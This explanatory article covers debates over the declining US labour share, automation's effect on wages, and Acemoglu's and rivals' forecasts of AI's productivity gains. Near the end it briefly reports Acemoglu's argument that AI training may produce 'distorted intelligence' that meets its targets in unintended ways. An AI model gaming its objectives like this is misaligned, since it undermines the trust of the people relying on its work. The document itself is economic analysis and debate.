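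Depreciation is the wear and ageing of equipment. Some economists subtract it from output because money needed to replace worn-out machines can't be spent on consumption. Suppose wages fall from 64% to 60% of output while depreciation rises from 12% to 16%. Labour's share of output after depreciation falls only from 72.7% to 71.4%. This net measure is better for judging who can afford to consume more, but the gross measure is better for testing the task model, because employers in that model compare a worker's wage with the full cost of a machine, including its replacement.

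Housing can also make capital's share look larger. National accounts count the rent homeowners would pay to live in their own homes as capital income, so more expensive housing lowers the labour share even if nothing changes at work. Matthew Rognlie showed in 2015 that housing accounts for most of the long-run rise in capital's net share in large rich economies. This effect can't explain the fall in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series, which leaves out owner-occupied homes.

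These corrections overlap and apply to different series, so adding them up would overstate their total effect. Barr thinks changes in how statisticians divide income explain part of the fall in labour's share of American income, but that a downward trend remains.

### Other rich countries

The United States looks unusual when economists measure labour's share of income the same way across countries. Cette, Koehl and Philippon (2019), in *Labor Shares in Some Advanced Economies*, corrected for self-employment, housing and the choice of start and end years, and found no general decline. They describe the American fall after 2000 as a puzzle. A study that starts around 1980 will find a large fall because labour shares in much of Europe were unusually high then, after a decade in which pay had outrun productivity.

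The European figures below are approximate, and the levels are not comparable because each country's series covers different income.

| Country | Income covered | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Businesses outside farming | 63.9% in early 2000, 52.8% in mid-2026 |
| Germany | National income, employees' pay only | 72% in 2000, 64% in 2007, above 70% by 2019 |
| France | Non-financial companies | Above 70% in the early 1980s, about 65% since the late 1980s |
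| Britain | Whole economy | About 60% since the late 1990s |

Germany's labour share fell sharply during several years of weak pay growth and then recovered, while its factories kept installing robots. This is hard to reconcile with the view that robots explain a falling national labour share. Robots may still have lowered the share, but other forces were evidently strong enough to outweigh any such effect.

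France's labour share may have looked stable partly because companies shifted profits to tax havens. Lopez Forero (2024), in *Aggregate Labor Share and Tax Havens*, found that when a French company set up in a tax haven, its recorded output in France dropped by 11.4% and its labour share rose by 2.6%. Some of the drop in output was a real decline in activity, but a company that books its profits abroad raises its measured labour share in France even if it pays its workers no more.

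### Which industries lost most?

The most direct evidence that automation reduced labour's share of income comes from comparing American industries. In their 2022 wage study, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that industries that automated more had larger falls in the labour share from 1987 to 2016, as the task model predicts. Robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery account for 45% of the variation in labour share changes across the 49 industries they studied.

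Acemoglu and Restrepo point out in *Automation and the Labor Share* (2020) that the fall in labour's share of income was also mostly in manufacturing. This favours causes that affected factories most, such as automation and trade, over causes that affected every employer.

However, the 45% figure describes differences between industries, and a comparison of industries cannot detect a cause that affects them all equally. It therefore does not mean that automation caused 45% of the national fall. Suppose that weaker unions reduce the labour share by four points in each of three industries, and that automation reduces it by a further zero, two and four points respectively. Automation then explains all the differences between the industries but only a third of the average fall (two points out of six).

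Spending can also move between industries. Suppose an economy has two industries of equal size, each with a labour share of 65%. Automation cuts the share in one of them to 55%, which would lower the national share to 60% if spending stayed evenly split. But automation also makes that industry's goods cheaper, and if customers buy only slightly more of them, the industry's share of total spending shrinks. If it shrinks from 50% to 30%, the national labour share is 62%.

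In *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, Autor and Salomons tested whether such shifts undo the loss, using four decades of industry data from many rich countries. They inferred automation from productivity gains that the same industry made in several countries at once. Those gains reduced employment and the labour share in the industry that made them. Growth elsewhere in the economy made up for the lost jobs but not for the fall in the labour share.

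This is the best evidence that the industry result carries over to whole economies, but productivity can rise for many reasons other than automation, including better management and better materials. Autor and Salomons also could not explain why the labour share fell faster in the 2000s.

### Large firms that pay out less in wages

The labour share can also fall when sales move between companies in the same industry. Autor, Dorn, Katz, Patterson and Van Reenen examined American companies between 1982 and 2012 in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020). Very large, productive companies, which pay out a small share of their income in wages, had gained sales from their rivals. The labour share fell most in industries where sales became most concentrated, and most of the fall came from sales moving to these companies rather than from changes inside the typical company.

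If large companies have a labour share of 45% and others 65%, the industry's labour share falls from 61% to 57% when large companies go from a fifth of its output to two-fifths. This can happen without any company replacing workers with machines.

Hubmer and Restrepo (2021), in *Not a Typical Firm*, offer an explanation based on automation. Automating a task has a fixed cost, so it suits large companies. A parcel-sorting system that costs $10 million and saves 50 cents a parcel pays for itself only after 20 million parcels. As machines get cheaper, large companies automate more tasks and the industry's labour share falls, even though the typical company's labour share rises. A stable labour share at the typical company is therefore consistent with automation at the largest ones, but it is equally consistent with companies growing because of a popular brand or a better website, so the pattern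 alone doesn't establish the cause.

### Profits, cheap machines, imports and unions

Weaker competition lets companies raise their markups, and the extra income goes to owners. If labour makes up 66% of costs and companies charge 10% above cost, the labour share is 60%. If the markup rises to 20%, the share falls to 55%. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated in 2020 that the average markup of listed American companies rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. A rise that large would have cut the labour share by a quarter, far more than it fell in those years. Critics such as James Traina found that most of the rise disappears once costs include marketing and management.

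Automation should raise the return that owners of machines earn on their investment, whereas higher markups should raise pure profit, which is profit beyond a normal return. Simcha Barkai (2020) found that between 1984 and 2014 the shares of both labour and capital fell in American companies, while pure profit rose. This finding seriously challenges the view that automation caused labour's share to fall. But the calculation depends on the return that investors require, which nobody observes directly, and small changes in that number can reclassify pure profit as ordinary income from capital.

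In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found that the labour share of companies worldwide fell by about five percentage points between 1975 and 2012. They attributed roughly half of the fall to cheaper computers and other equipment. Their explanation works only if companies respond to lower prices by buying much more equipment. If machines become 10% cheaper, purchases have to rise by more than 11% for total spending on machines, and so capital's income, to increase.

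Cheaper machines reduce labour's share of income only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour exceeds one. *Capital Composition and the Declining Labor Share* objects that most estimates are around or below one, which would leave labour's share unchanged or raise it. The objection is much weaker against Acemoglu and Restrepo. In their model, automation lets machines do tasks they previously could not, and this lowers the labour share even if companies respond little to the price of existing machines.

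Offshoring lowers labour's measured share of income when the work moved abroad is labour-intensive. Suppose a company's design and branding account for $60 million of value and $25 million of wages, while its assembly plant produces $40 million of value and pays $35 million in wages. The company's labour share is 60%. If assembly moves abroad, the labour share of its remaining American operations is 42%. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin found that the labour share fell more in industries that were more exposed to imports. They estimated that imports could explain 3.3 percentage points of the 3.9-point fall in employees' share of income between 1987 and 2011. They present this as a leading possibility rather than a proven cause, since the same industries were also automating.

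Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers (2020) emphasise the decline of workers' bargaining power. They estimate that the extra pay workers obtained through unions and generous employers fell by about half between the early 1980s and the 2010s, which would be enough to explain the whole fall in the labour share. But the timing fits this explanation poorly. Union membership in American private companies fell from 17% in 1983 to 9% in 2000, while the labour share held up, and has fallen only to about 6% since. Elsby and colleagues also found little sign that the labour share fell most in the industries where union membership fell most.

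Together, these estimates add up to several times the actual fall. *On the welfare implications of automation* attributes half of the fall to the growing share of income earned by information technology, so computers and imports alone would account for more than the total. Gene Grossman and Ezra Oberfield criticised the whole field for this in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (2022). A study that examines one cause tends to attribute to it the effects of others that occurred in the same places. Large companies also bought more software, moved more work abroad and faced fewer unions, so some of the rival explanations describe the same events.

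### Cowen's challenge

The economist Tyler Cowen put the sceptical case to Acemoglu in a July 2026 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026). Cowen said that, with share-based pay included, the US labour share had fallen only from 62% to 60%, which was "hardly a tragedy", but he gave neither dates nor a source. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' series has fallen by about 11 points since 2000, and including share-based pay could not reduce that fall to two points. Even if the correction found for manufacturing applied to the whole economy and removed a third of the fall, more than seven points would remain. A fall of two points is possible only with a different measure, an earlier end date or several corrections at once.

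Acemoglu replied that studies of companies and industries clearly show automation reducing the labour share. He agreed that the national picture was "more complicated" because business had shifted towards different kinds of company, which he called Walmart effects. He also said that a lower labour share need not mean a lower wage. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) go further and argue that a falling share is more likely to raise wages. They prove that, in a competitive economy, wages are highest at a particular labour share, which depends on capital per worker. When the labour share is above that level, further automation raises wages because output grows by more than labour's share shrinks. Their result concerns wages in general, so it may not hold for a group that loses most of its tasks.

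Cowen also cited a new French study, which Acemoglu said he did not know. Barany, Patel and Siegel (2026), in *Does Automation Lower the Labor Share?*, use administrative data on French companies from 1994 to 2019 to test the task model's prediction that companies that automate more will lose more of their routine jobs and have larger falls in their labour share. Within companies, however, changes in the share of routine jobs had either no relationship with changes in the labour share or a negative one, so companies that moved away from routine work sometimes paid out more of their income in wages. Barany and colleagues conclude that automation is not driving the labour share in France.

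Acemoglu could reply to this study that a fall in the share of routine jobs is an imperfect sign of automation. If a company hires 50 engineers and keeps all its machine operators, its share of routine jobs falls without any automation, and its labour share may well rise. He could not answer the study by distinguishing company evidence from national evidence, because the study examines companies, where he considers the evidence clearest.

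In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo found that the labour share of French manufacturers that bought robots fell by about four percentage points relative to others. Those companies were only about 1% of manufacturers, though they employed about a fifth of the workers. Robots may therefore lower the labour share of the companies that install them without much effect on the labour share of France as a whole, so both French results can be correct.

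## Why did automation go with rising wages at other times and in other countries?

In earlier periods of automation, wages rose because productivity grew faster and new kinds of work appeared for people whose tasks had gone to machines. It is less clear why workers did better in other countries, but labour shortages, exports and job security probably mattered at least as much as how companies used robots.

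Since the Industrial Revolution, machines have taken over most of the spinning, weaving, ploughing and digging that people once did, and wages in rich countries are now many times higher. Cowen raised this as an objection in the Conversations with Tyler interview. Any theory in which automation can lower wages has to account for this history.

Automation raises the average wage when investors can supply enough machines, so growth in capital partly explains why wages rose alongside it. Autor and Kausik estimate that the falling labour share contributed about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because output grew by more than labour's share of it shrank. Their estimate assumes that markets are competitive and that technology, rather than market power, caused the fall.

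Capital growth less easily explains why workers still receive more than half of national income. In the task model, two centuries of automation should by itself have reduced their share to a small fraction. Acemoglu argues that new tasks kept creating work for people. He told Cowen that automation contributed to the fast wage growth from the 1940s to the 1970s, but that technologies that created new tasks contributed more.

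Acemoglu and Johnson also argue that most people's real incomes stagnated early in the Industrial Revolution, when textile machines replaced artisans. Smith, in *Book review*, counters with figures from the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, which show that British real wages rose by about 12% and output per worker by about 16% between 1770 and 1820. The profit share later grew a lot, but mostly at the expense of landowners. On these figures, average wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did, although pay collapsed for some groups, such as handloom weavers.

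### Tasks lost and tasks gained

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how quickly American workers lost and gained tasks before and after 1987. They measured labour demand as total pay per head of population.

| Effect on US labour demand, per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement, from new tasks | +0.47% | +0.35% |
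| Productivity | +2.4% | +1.5% |
| Total pay per head, all causes | +2.5% | +1.3% |

Before 1987, the new tasks workers gained offset those they lost to automation. Over the next thirty years, automation displaced workers almost 50% faster and new tasks appeared 25% more slowly, which reduced labour demand by about 10%. According to *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, the labour share before 1987 held steady in manufacturing, services, construction and farming, and slipped only in mining and transport.

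But most of the slowdown in pay came from slower productivity growth. Annual growth in pay per head fell by about 1.2 percentage points. Productivity accounts for about 0.9 points of that, and the change in tasks for 0.3. Smith similarly suggests that wages stagnated because productivity did. The two causes overlap, since new tasks raise output and so-so automation adds little to it, but nobody has shown that a shift from new tasks to so-so automation explains most of the productivity slowdown.

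The estimates are also indirect, because there are no statistics on the number of tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo took the changes in labour share in about 60 industries and subtracted the part that relative prices could explain. Suppose an industry's labour share falls from 60% to 57%, or by about 5%, while pay rises by 10% relative to the cost of machines, after allowing for improvements in both. They assume that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is 0.8, so more expensive labour should have raised the share by 0.8% (0.2 × 0.4 × 10%). The unexplained fall is therefore nearly 6%, which they attribute to displacement. They attribute unexplained rises to new tasks.

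The method assumes that over any five years an industry either loses tasks or gains them, but not both. An industry that lost 6% and gained 5% would appear to have lost 1% and gained nothing, so both columns probably understate the changes. Offshoring and higher markups also lower the labour share, so they would appear as displacement. As a check, Acemoglu and Restrepo show that industries with more robots lost more tasks on this measure, and industries whose occupations had more new job titles gained more.

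The break at 1987 comes from the industry statistics, not from a test of when the pattern changed. Most of the 1980s, when the pay of less-educated men fell fastest, fall in the earlier period, when gains and losses balanced. The decomposition therefore supports a change in the late twentieth century, but not specifically in 1980.

### New job titles

Job titles provide more direct evidence of new work. The US Census Bureau uses an index of about 30,000 occupational titles to classify people's descriptions of their jobs, and its staff update the index every decade. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compares successive editions and treats each added title as new work. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "fingernail technician" in 2000 and "solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018.

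Most Americans now work in specialties that have appeared since 1940. (Acemoglu gave Cowen a lower figure, 40% to 50%.) Before 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and clerical jobs. Since then it has been mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services, so less of it has suited displaced machinists or typists.

Autor and colleagues also sorted American patents by comparing their wording with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as automation if its wording resembled descriptions of the tasks workers perform, and as augmentation if it resembled descriptions of what an occupation produces. For example, they counted a 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine as automation for mail handlers, and a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails as augmentation for beauty workers.

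Occupations exposed to augmentation gained new titles, jobs and total pay, while those exposed to automation lost jobs and pay, and automation did not lead to new titles. Autor and colleagues found the same pattern when they predicted each occupation's patents from breakthroughs two decades earlier, which makes it less likely that growing occupations simply attracted inventors. They also found that automation reduced labour demand more after 1980 than before, while augmentation raised it no more than before, but they warn that their measures are too rough to settle this.

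A new job title doesn't always mean a new task. People painted nails for money long before 2000, and the title mostly reflects growth in the occupation. New titles also appear more slowly when demand is weak, and they were rarer in occupations exposed to Chinese imports. Trade, rather than the technologies that companies chose, may therefore explain some of the missing blue-collar work.

Technology may also have favoured educated workers well before 1980. In *Real Work*, Lewis (2025) summarises research by Huben Liu and colleagues, who find that technology consistently raised demand for better-paid occupations requiring more education over the twentieth century. If so, less-educated workers may have done well at mid-century partly because the spread of schooling made them scarcer, as the older model of a race between education and technology implies.

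### Unions, managers and engineers

Acemoglu and Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that companies and other powerful groups choose whether to develop machines that replace workers or machines that make workers more useful. In their account, these groups are more likely to choose the second kind when workers have more power.

Electrification is one of the book's main examples of a good outcome. Gans recounts in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?* that engineers and managers used electric power to reorganise factories, which created fairly well-paid blue-collar tasks such as welding, punching and specialised machine work. Larger factories also needed more clerks, wholesalers and shops. After the Second World War, unions pressed employers to train workers for new machinery. Acemoglu and Johnson say that from the 1970s unions weakened, managers increasingly treated labour as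 a cost to cut, and software engineers concentrated on replacing people.

There is good evidence that managers' aims affect pay. In a 2022 study, Acemoglu, Alex He and Daniel le Maire found that wages fell by 6% in American companies and 3% in Danish ones within five years after they appointed a manager with a business degree. Output, investment and employment grew no faster, so these managers seem to have shared less of the profit with workers. But the study does not show that these managers chose different machines.

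Smith says the book gives no example of a union or government pushing a company towards a different technology. He points out that training people for machines already on their way does not change which machines arrive. He also doubts that inventors can know in advance whether a product will create more tasks than it removes.

A possible example from outside the book comes from the historian David Noble, whose *Forces of Production* (1984) described two ways of automating machine tools after the Second World War. One recorded a skilled machinist's movements and replayed them, while the other, numerical control, used programs that engineers wrote away from the shop floor. Noble argued that managers preferred numerical control partly because it took power away from machinists. But numerical control could also cut complicated aircraft parts that a machinist could not easily demonstrate, so power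 was not the only reason to choose it.

Smith's other main criticism is that Acemoglu and Johnson fit the theory to each period after the fact. They count looms as harmful and the telegraph as helpful, although the telegraph replaced messengers. Later versions of those looms spread through China and Bangladesh while wages there rose quickly. The task model can explain this, because many Asian garment workers came from farms where they had produced less, so the factories gave them new tasks. But a theory that can explain both outcomes needs a measure of displacement that is independent of wages. The patent study provides one for the United States, but the book offers few such measures for earlier centuries.

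Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, accepts that companies have a choice, and thinks the differences between countries are strong evidence for it. But he disagrees with the book's view of AI. He expects companies to adopt it only where the gains are large enough to justify reorganising their work. His argument should apply to older technologies too, since factories took decades to reorganise around electricity. But reorganising is also a cost to the economy, so a technology can save a lot on each task and still bring only a small net gain.

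### Carmakers abroad

Acemoglu told Cowen that when Japanese, South Korean and, to some extent, German carmakers introduced robots, they redesigned jobs and created many new tasks, which American companies did not do. He cited no evidence for this in the interview. Other research supports his claim most strongly for Japan.

In *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos compared assembly plants at the end of the 1980s.

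| Assembly plants | Workers in teams | Training for a new worker | Labour per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese-owned, in Japan | 69% | 380 hours | 17 hours |
| Japanese-owned, in North America | 71% | 370 hours | 21 hours |
| American-owned, in North America | 17% | 46 hours | 25 hours |
| In Europe | 1% | 173 hours | 36 hours |

Japanese companies organised work in North America much as they did at home, so their methods did not depend on Japanese culture or law. Their workers checked quality, solved problems and rotated between jobs. Yet these plants used less labour per car than their rivals. Job redesign made work more varied and skilled but did not by itself create more jobs. Growing sales and a commitment to keep permanent staff are more likely reasons why Japanese carmakers avoided American-style job cuts.

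Smith objects that Japanese manufacturing wages have fallen since the early 1990s, while American ones stagnated. That is a good reason not to treat Japan as a model for pay, but it is weaker evidence about robots' effect on pay, because Japan's long economic slump affected wages in every industry.

The best evidence from Germany is the finding by Dauth and his co-authors that employers reassigned workers to new tasks. Works councils, elected staff bodies with legal rights over transfers and dismissals, probably encouraged this. German carmakers also had growing export markets, which made it easier to keep people on.

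South Korea fits Acemoglu's description worst. Hyung Je Jo and other researchers who have studied Hyundai say its engineers automated heavily so that the company would depend less on the skills of its assembly workers, with whom it had bitter disputes. Hyundai's permanent workers still remained among the best-paid factory workers in the country, largely because they had a strong union. Bargaining power can evidently protect pay even where a company does little to redesign jobs.

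The three countries also had ageing workforces. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo found that ageing explains about 35% of the differences between countries in robot adoption. A robot does less harm when it takes over from a retiring welder than when it replaces one in mid-career.

### Machines that answer a shortage

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, examine what happens when fewer young people enter the workforce. They compare places by their birth rates twenty years earlier, since current wages can affect who moves in but not past births. In American commuting zones with one fewer birth per 100 people in 1940, wages grew by about 16% more between 1960 and 2020. Controlling for education, region, population density and industry reduces this to about 7%, still clearly above zero. Total local earnings did not detectably fall.

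The results across countries are much weaker. One fewer birth per 100 people in 1950 was associated with about 26% more growth in output per working-age adult by 2020. With all the controls, the estimate falls to 4%, with a standard error of 12 points.

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a shortage of young workers encouraged labour-saving technology, but they have only indirect evidence. Places with low birth rates shifted towards high-tech industries, but the increase in automation patents is statistically clear only in the first decade. A comparison of 31 countries after the Second World War also supports their explanation. Military deaths, which were mostly of young men, were followed by higher income per head, but civilian deaths were not.

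Smith suspects that the American result reflects the rise of cities such as Boston and San Francisco, which had low birth rates in 1940 and later attracted talented people and technology companies. The estimates give him some support, because the effect is only a third as large when small commuting zones count as much as big ones. The effect remains when each zone is compared with itself over two thirty-year periods, so permanent differences between cities can't explain it, but a movement of talented people that began after 1970 still could.

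Smith also argues that the paper contradicts *Robots and Jobs* on productivity. If automation adds little to productivity, as Acemoglu has argued, it cannot also make up for an ageing population. When Cowen asked him a similar question, Acemoglu replied that automation is not bad in itself and can be very important for growth when it responds to a shortage of workers. He added that both lines of research use the same task model.

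The worked example with a fixed stock of machines shows how this is possible. Suppose machines take over two percentage points of tasks and cut the cost of those tasks by 10%.

| | Same workforce | 10% fewer workers |
|---|---|---|
| Wage before automation | $60,000 | $62,600 |
| Saving on the automated tasks | 10% | 19% |
| Wage after automation | $58,100 | $60,800 |

The same machines save more money because the shortage has raised wages. Workers still end up earning more than the original $60,000, although automation has cancelled $1,800 of the $2,600 increase that the shortage gave them. Similarly, in the birth-rate paper's model, automation reduces what younger workers add to output, and the gains go to capital and to older, skilled workers. In *Robots and Jobs*, by contrast, robots spread whether or not local employers were short of staff. Acemoglu's reply therefore works for wages.

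It explains productivity less well. In the example, total output falls by nearly 6% because there are fewer workers, whereas in the commuting zones total earnings held up. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that technology and investment would have to add about 4% to output to offset the smaller workforce resulting from one fewer birth per 100 people. Yet Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that all American automation from 1980 to 2016 raised total factor productivity by at most 3.4%. Either labour-saving technology has raised productivity much more than their earlier research implies, or something else, such as the clustering of talent that Smith describes, caused much of the wage growth.

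A shortage does not guarantee higher pay for the scarce workers, either. The birth-rate paper's wage results are averages across age groups, so they do not show whether young workers gained. In 2018, Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel studied the end of the bracero programme, which had brought Mexican labourers to American farms until 1964. Farmers responded to the loss of almost half a million workers by mechanising and changing crops, and the wages of the remaining farm workers did not measurably rise.

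## How large an effect does Acemoglu expect from AI, and why do others expect more?

Acemoglu predicted in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by at most 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. In July 2026 he said he would choose a somewhat higher number. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and got a gain ten times as large. Others have modelled AI that can do nearly all work, and in some of their scenarios the economy grows by 15% a year or more. They disagree with Acemoglu mostly about how many tasks AI will take on, how much it will save on each, and how quickly firms will use it.

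### The 2024 forecast

Acemoglu wrote *The simple macroeconomics of AI* in 2024 and published it in the journal *Economic Policy* the following year. He relied on a result called Hulten's theorem. When a technology makes some tasks cheaper, TFP rises by roughly those tasks' share of national output multiplied by the proportion of their cost that it saves. If the tasks make up 5% of output and their cost falls by a fifth, TFP rises by about 1%. Acemoglu built his forecast from four numbers:

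TFP gain over ten years = 20% (share of output from tasks exposed to AI) × 23% (share of those tasks that are profitable to automate) × 27% (saving on labour costs) × 53.5% (labour's share of the cost of those tasks) = 0.66%

The 20% comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), in which Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues rated thousands of work tasks by whether a language model could at least halve the time they take without lowering quality. Acemoglu converted the ratings into a share of output.

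He took the 23% from *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), a study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues. They found that, at the costs of the time, replacing workers made financial sense for only 23% of the wages paid for visual tasks that AI could do. A small bakery, for example, could use a camera to check its ingredients, but would save too little of its bakers' time to pay for the system. Acemoglu used the 23% to estimate how much of the exposed work firms would find worth automating within ten years.

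The 27% is the average of two early experiments. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that ChatGPT cut the time professionals took over short writing tasks by 40%. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant helped customer-support staff solve 14% more problems an hour. (Solving 14% more problems an hour saves only 12% of the time per problem, but this barely changes the average.) The last number is included because AI in these experiments saved labour but not other costs, such as offices and equipment.

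Acemoglu thought even 0.66% might be too high. Both experiments tested work that is easy for AI to learn, because there is a clear measure of success. Finding the cause of a patient's persistent cough is harder, since the right answer depends on context and may never become certain. He lowered his forecast to about 0.53% to allow for such tasks. The formula gives roughly that figure if a quarter of the exposed work is hard and AI saves only a quarter as much on it as on the rest.

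GDP should rise by more than TFP because higher productivity attracts investment. Acemoglu expected a GDP gain of about 1% over the decade, or about 1.5% if AI set off an investment boom.

The formula covers only two of the four ways that Acemoglu's paper says AI could raise output. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the online forum LessWrong, discusses all four. AI can automate more tasks and help people with the tasks they keep, and his headline figure includes both of these effects. AI can also improve machines that already do a task, and create new tasks and products. He left these out chiefly because he expected new products and scientific discoveries to take longer than ten years to matter much. But new tasks are what raised wages in his account of the twentieth century, so the forecast omits the benefit that his own theory treats as most important for workers.

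### Inequality and capital's share

In the 2024 paper, Acemoglu expected AI to increase inequality by less than he had found for earlier automation, because tasks exposed to AI are spread more evenly across groups of workers than the routine tasks that robots and software took over. But he found no evidence that AI would reduce inequality, even though both experiments had helped the least skilled workers most. A tool that helps one group of workers can also lower the price of their work.

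He also expected income to move from labour to capital. The four inputs imply an upper limit of about 2.5% of national income. Firms would automate 4.6% of tasks by value (20% × 23%), and labour accounts for 53.5% of the cost of those tasks. The limit assumes that AI takes over all of this labour and that spending on the tasks does not change. The true figure should be lower, because in both experiments AI assisted workers rather than replacing them.

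### What Acemoglu says now

Acemoglu restated the forecast in *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, an essay in the first issue of *The Humanist Review of AI* (July 2026), which 虎嗅网 published in Chinese as *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026). He writes that two years earlier he had estimated that AI would replace no more than 5% of the work people do within ten years. He expected that by the end of the 2020s AI would be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks, which make up about 20% of the economy's work, and that firms would automate about a quarter of that work within those ten years.

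The 5% figure is the 2024 calculation in round numbers, but people have since quoted it as a new prediction. In October, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, cited it on X as a forecast for the next ten years, according to the Chinese news site 新浪网's *10年内仅5%* (2026). AI could also replace 5% of work without eliminating any jobs, for example by taking over two hours of every 40-hour week.

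In the Conversations with Tyler interview, also from July, Cowen asked whether the rapid growth of AI companies had changed Acemoglu's mind. Acemoglu said he stood by the method, but the numbers "would be different". He said models had advanced faster than he expected, while the applications that ordinary firms need had developed "pretty sluggishly". He would revise the forecast "up a little bit, but not radically". He added that it "would be a game-changer" if small and medium-sized firms could buy many ready-made applications within two or three years.

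Cowen suggested that AI might add half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, as information technology did in the late 1990s. That would be about 5% over a decade, more than seven times Acemoglu's original figure. Acemoglu replied that the 1990s boom followed about twenty years of investment, and that growth over the whole period was unremarkable. He expects the same from AI, with one or two very good years in an otherwise ordinary decade.

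In his essay, Acemoglu gives two precedents for slow adoption. New York and London had central power stations by 1881, but even in the 1920s only about half of factories and homes used electricity. The other precedent is speech recognition, which he has relied on since he injured both arms by typing in 1997. The program he bought, Dragon NaturallySpeaking, was already about 95% accurate. Its maker was sold to a company that soon went bankrupt, and later owners concentrated on hospitals and businesses. He finds today's dictation software for personal computers only slightly better than that of 2000.

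Electricity is a better comparison for AI than Dragon, the speech recognition software. Factories had to reorganise their work before they benefited from electricity, and many firms will have to do the same for AI. Dragon's history largely reflects bad luck at a single company. Other firms greatly improved speech recognition on phones and in transcription services, and AI has many competing developers.

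### Do the inputs still hold?

AI in late 2026 is much more capable than the 2024 inputs reflect. AI agents, which carry out many steps without supervision, often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Acemoglu had expected AI to do simple tasks first and take longer to reach complicated cognitive work.

The exposure figure of 20% therefore looks too low. Eloundou and her colleagues rated what a language model could do mostly by itself in 2023. They also estimated that, with software built around the model, between 47% and 56% of tasks could take half as long. Agents are software of this kind, so near half is probably a better estimate of the share of tasks AI can now affect.

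Success in software doesn't show that AI can do other work equally well. Thousands of automatic tests can check a program, which gives AI the clear measure of success that Acemoglu considers necessary for learning. So day-long programming tasks, though complicated, are not hard in his sense. AI's success at them is strong evidence against his belief that it would be limited to simple tasks for some years, but weaker evidence that it will soon manage a difficult patient or a failing school.

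The estimate of 23% is also out of date. It reflects the high cost of building a separate vision system for each workplace, whereas a firm can now rent a general-purpose model by the month and instruct it in English. More of the exposed work should therefore be profitable to automate. But firms face other obstacles too, since they need to reorganise, check the results and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

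When agents complete a task, they can save far more than 27% of its labour cost. If a programmer spends one hour explaining and checking work that used to take eight, the firm saves 88% of the labour cost, less the price of the AI. In his essay, Acemoglu replies that engineers spend a lot of time correcting AI-written code, and that many studies have found no significant productivity gain at most firms that adopted AI. He also suspects that AI will become less dependable as people ask more of it. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) reproduces an October exchange in which Acemoglu argues that training methods may be producing "distorted intelligence", which meets its targets in unintended ways. Gans replies that AI can be both distorted and extremely capable.

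Adhikari (2026), in *AI Economics*, compares Acemoglu's forecast of 0.06 percentage points a year with a forecast of 0.7 to 1.2 points based on records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Both assume that AI affects tasks worth 18–20% of wages. Adhikari attributes most of the difference to estimates of how much AI speeds up work. The experiments behind Acemoglu's forecast found that AI made people 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast, while the usage records suggest 9 to 12 times.

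Speed alone cannot explain so large a difference in Acemoglu's formula. Working ten times as fast saves 90% of the time, which is only 3.3 times the 27% saving he uses, and raises his forecast to 2.2% over ten years. The forecast reaches almost 10% only if firms also use AI on nearly all exposed tasks instead of 23% of them. The usage records probably also overstate the typical saving, because people choose to use AI where it helps them most.

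### The same formula with other numbers

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, moderate changes to several of them can produce a very different forecast. If half of tasks are exposed, half of those are profitable to automate, and AI saves 30% of their total cost, TFP rises by 7.5%. If the 30% applies only to labour costs, as in Acemoglu's version, the gain is 4%. The table below uses his labour share of 53.5%, except in the last row, where Aghion and Bunel use 57%.

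| Assumptions | Tasks exposed | Profitable to automate | Saving on labour | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's forecast | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| More tasks exposed | 50% | 23% | 27% | 1.7% |
| More of them profitable | 20% | 50% | 27% | 1.4% |
| Larger saving | 20% | 23% | 60% | 1.5% |
| All three changes | 50% | 50% | 60% | 8.0% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% |

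Aghion and Bunel published *AI and Growth* in 2024, soon after Acemoglu's paper. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator from the research centre Acemoglu runs with Autor and Johnson, lists their inputs beside his. They differ most on exposure, where their figure is three times his. Their saving of 40% matches the writing experiment's result. They put the middle of their range at 6.8%, or 0.68 percentage points a year, with the range running from about Acemoglu's estimate to 1.24 points a year. As a check, they calculated what AI would add if it matched electricity in the 1920s or computers in the late 1990s, and got 0.8 to 1.3 points a year.

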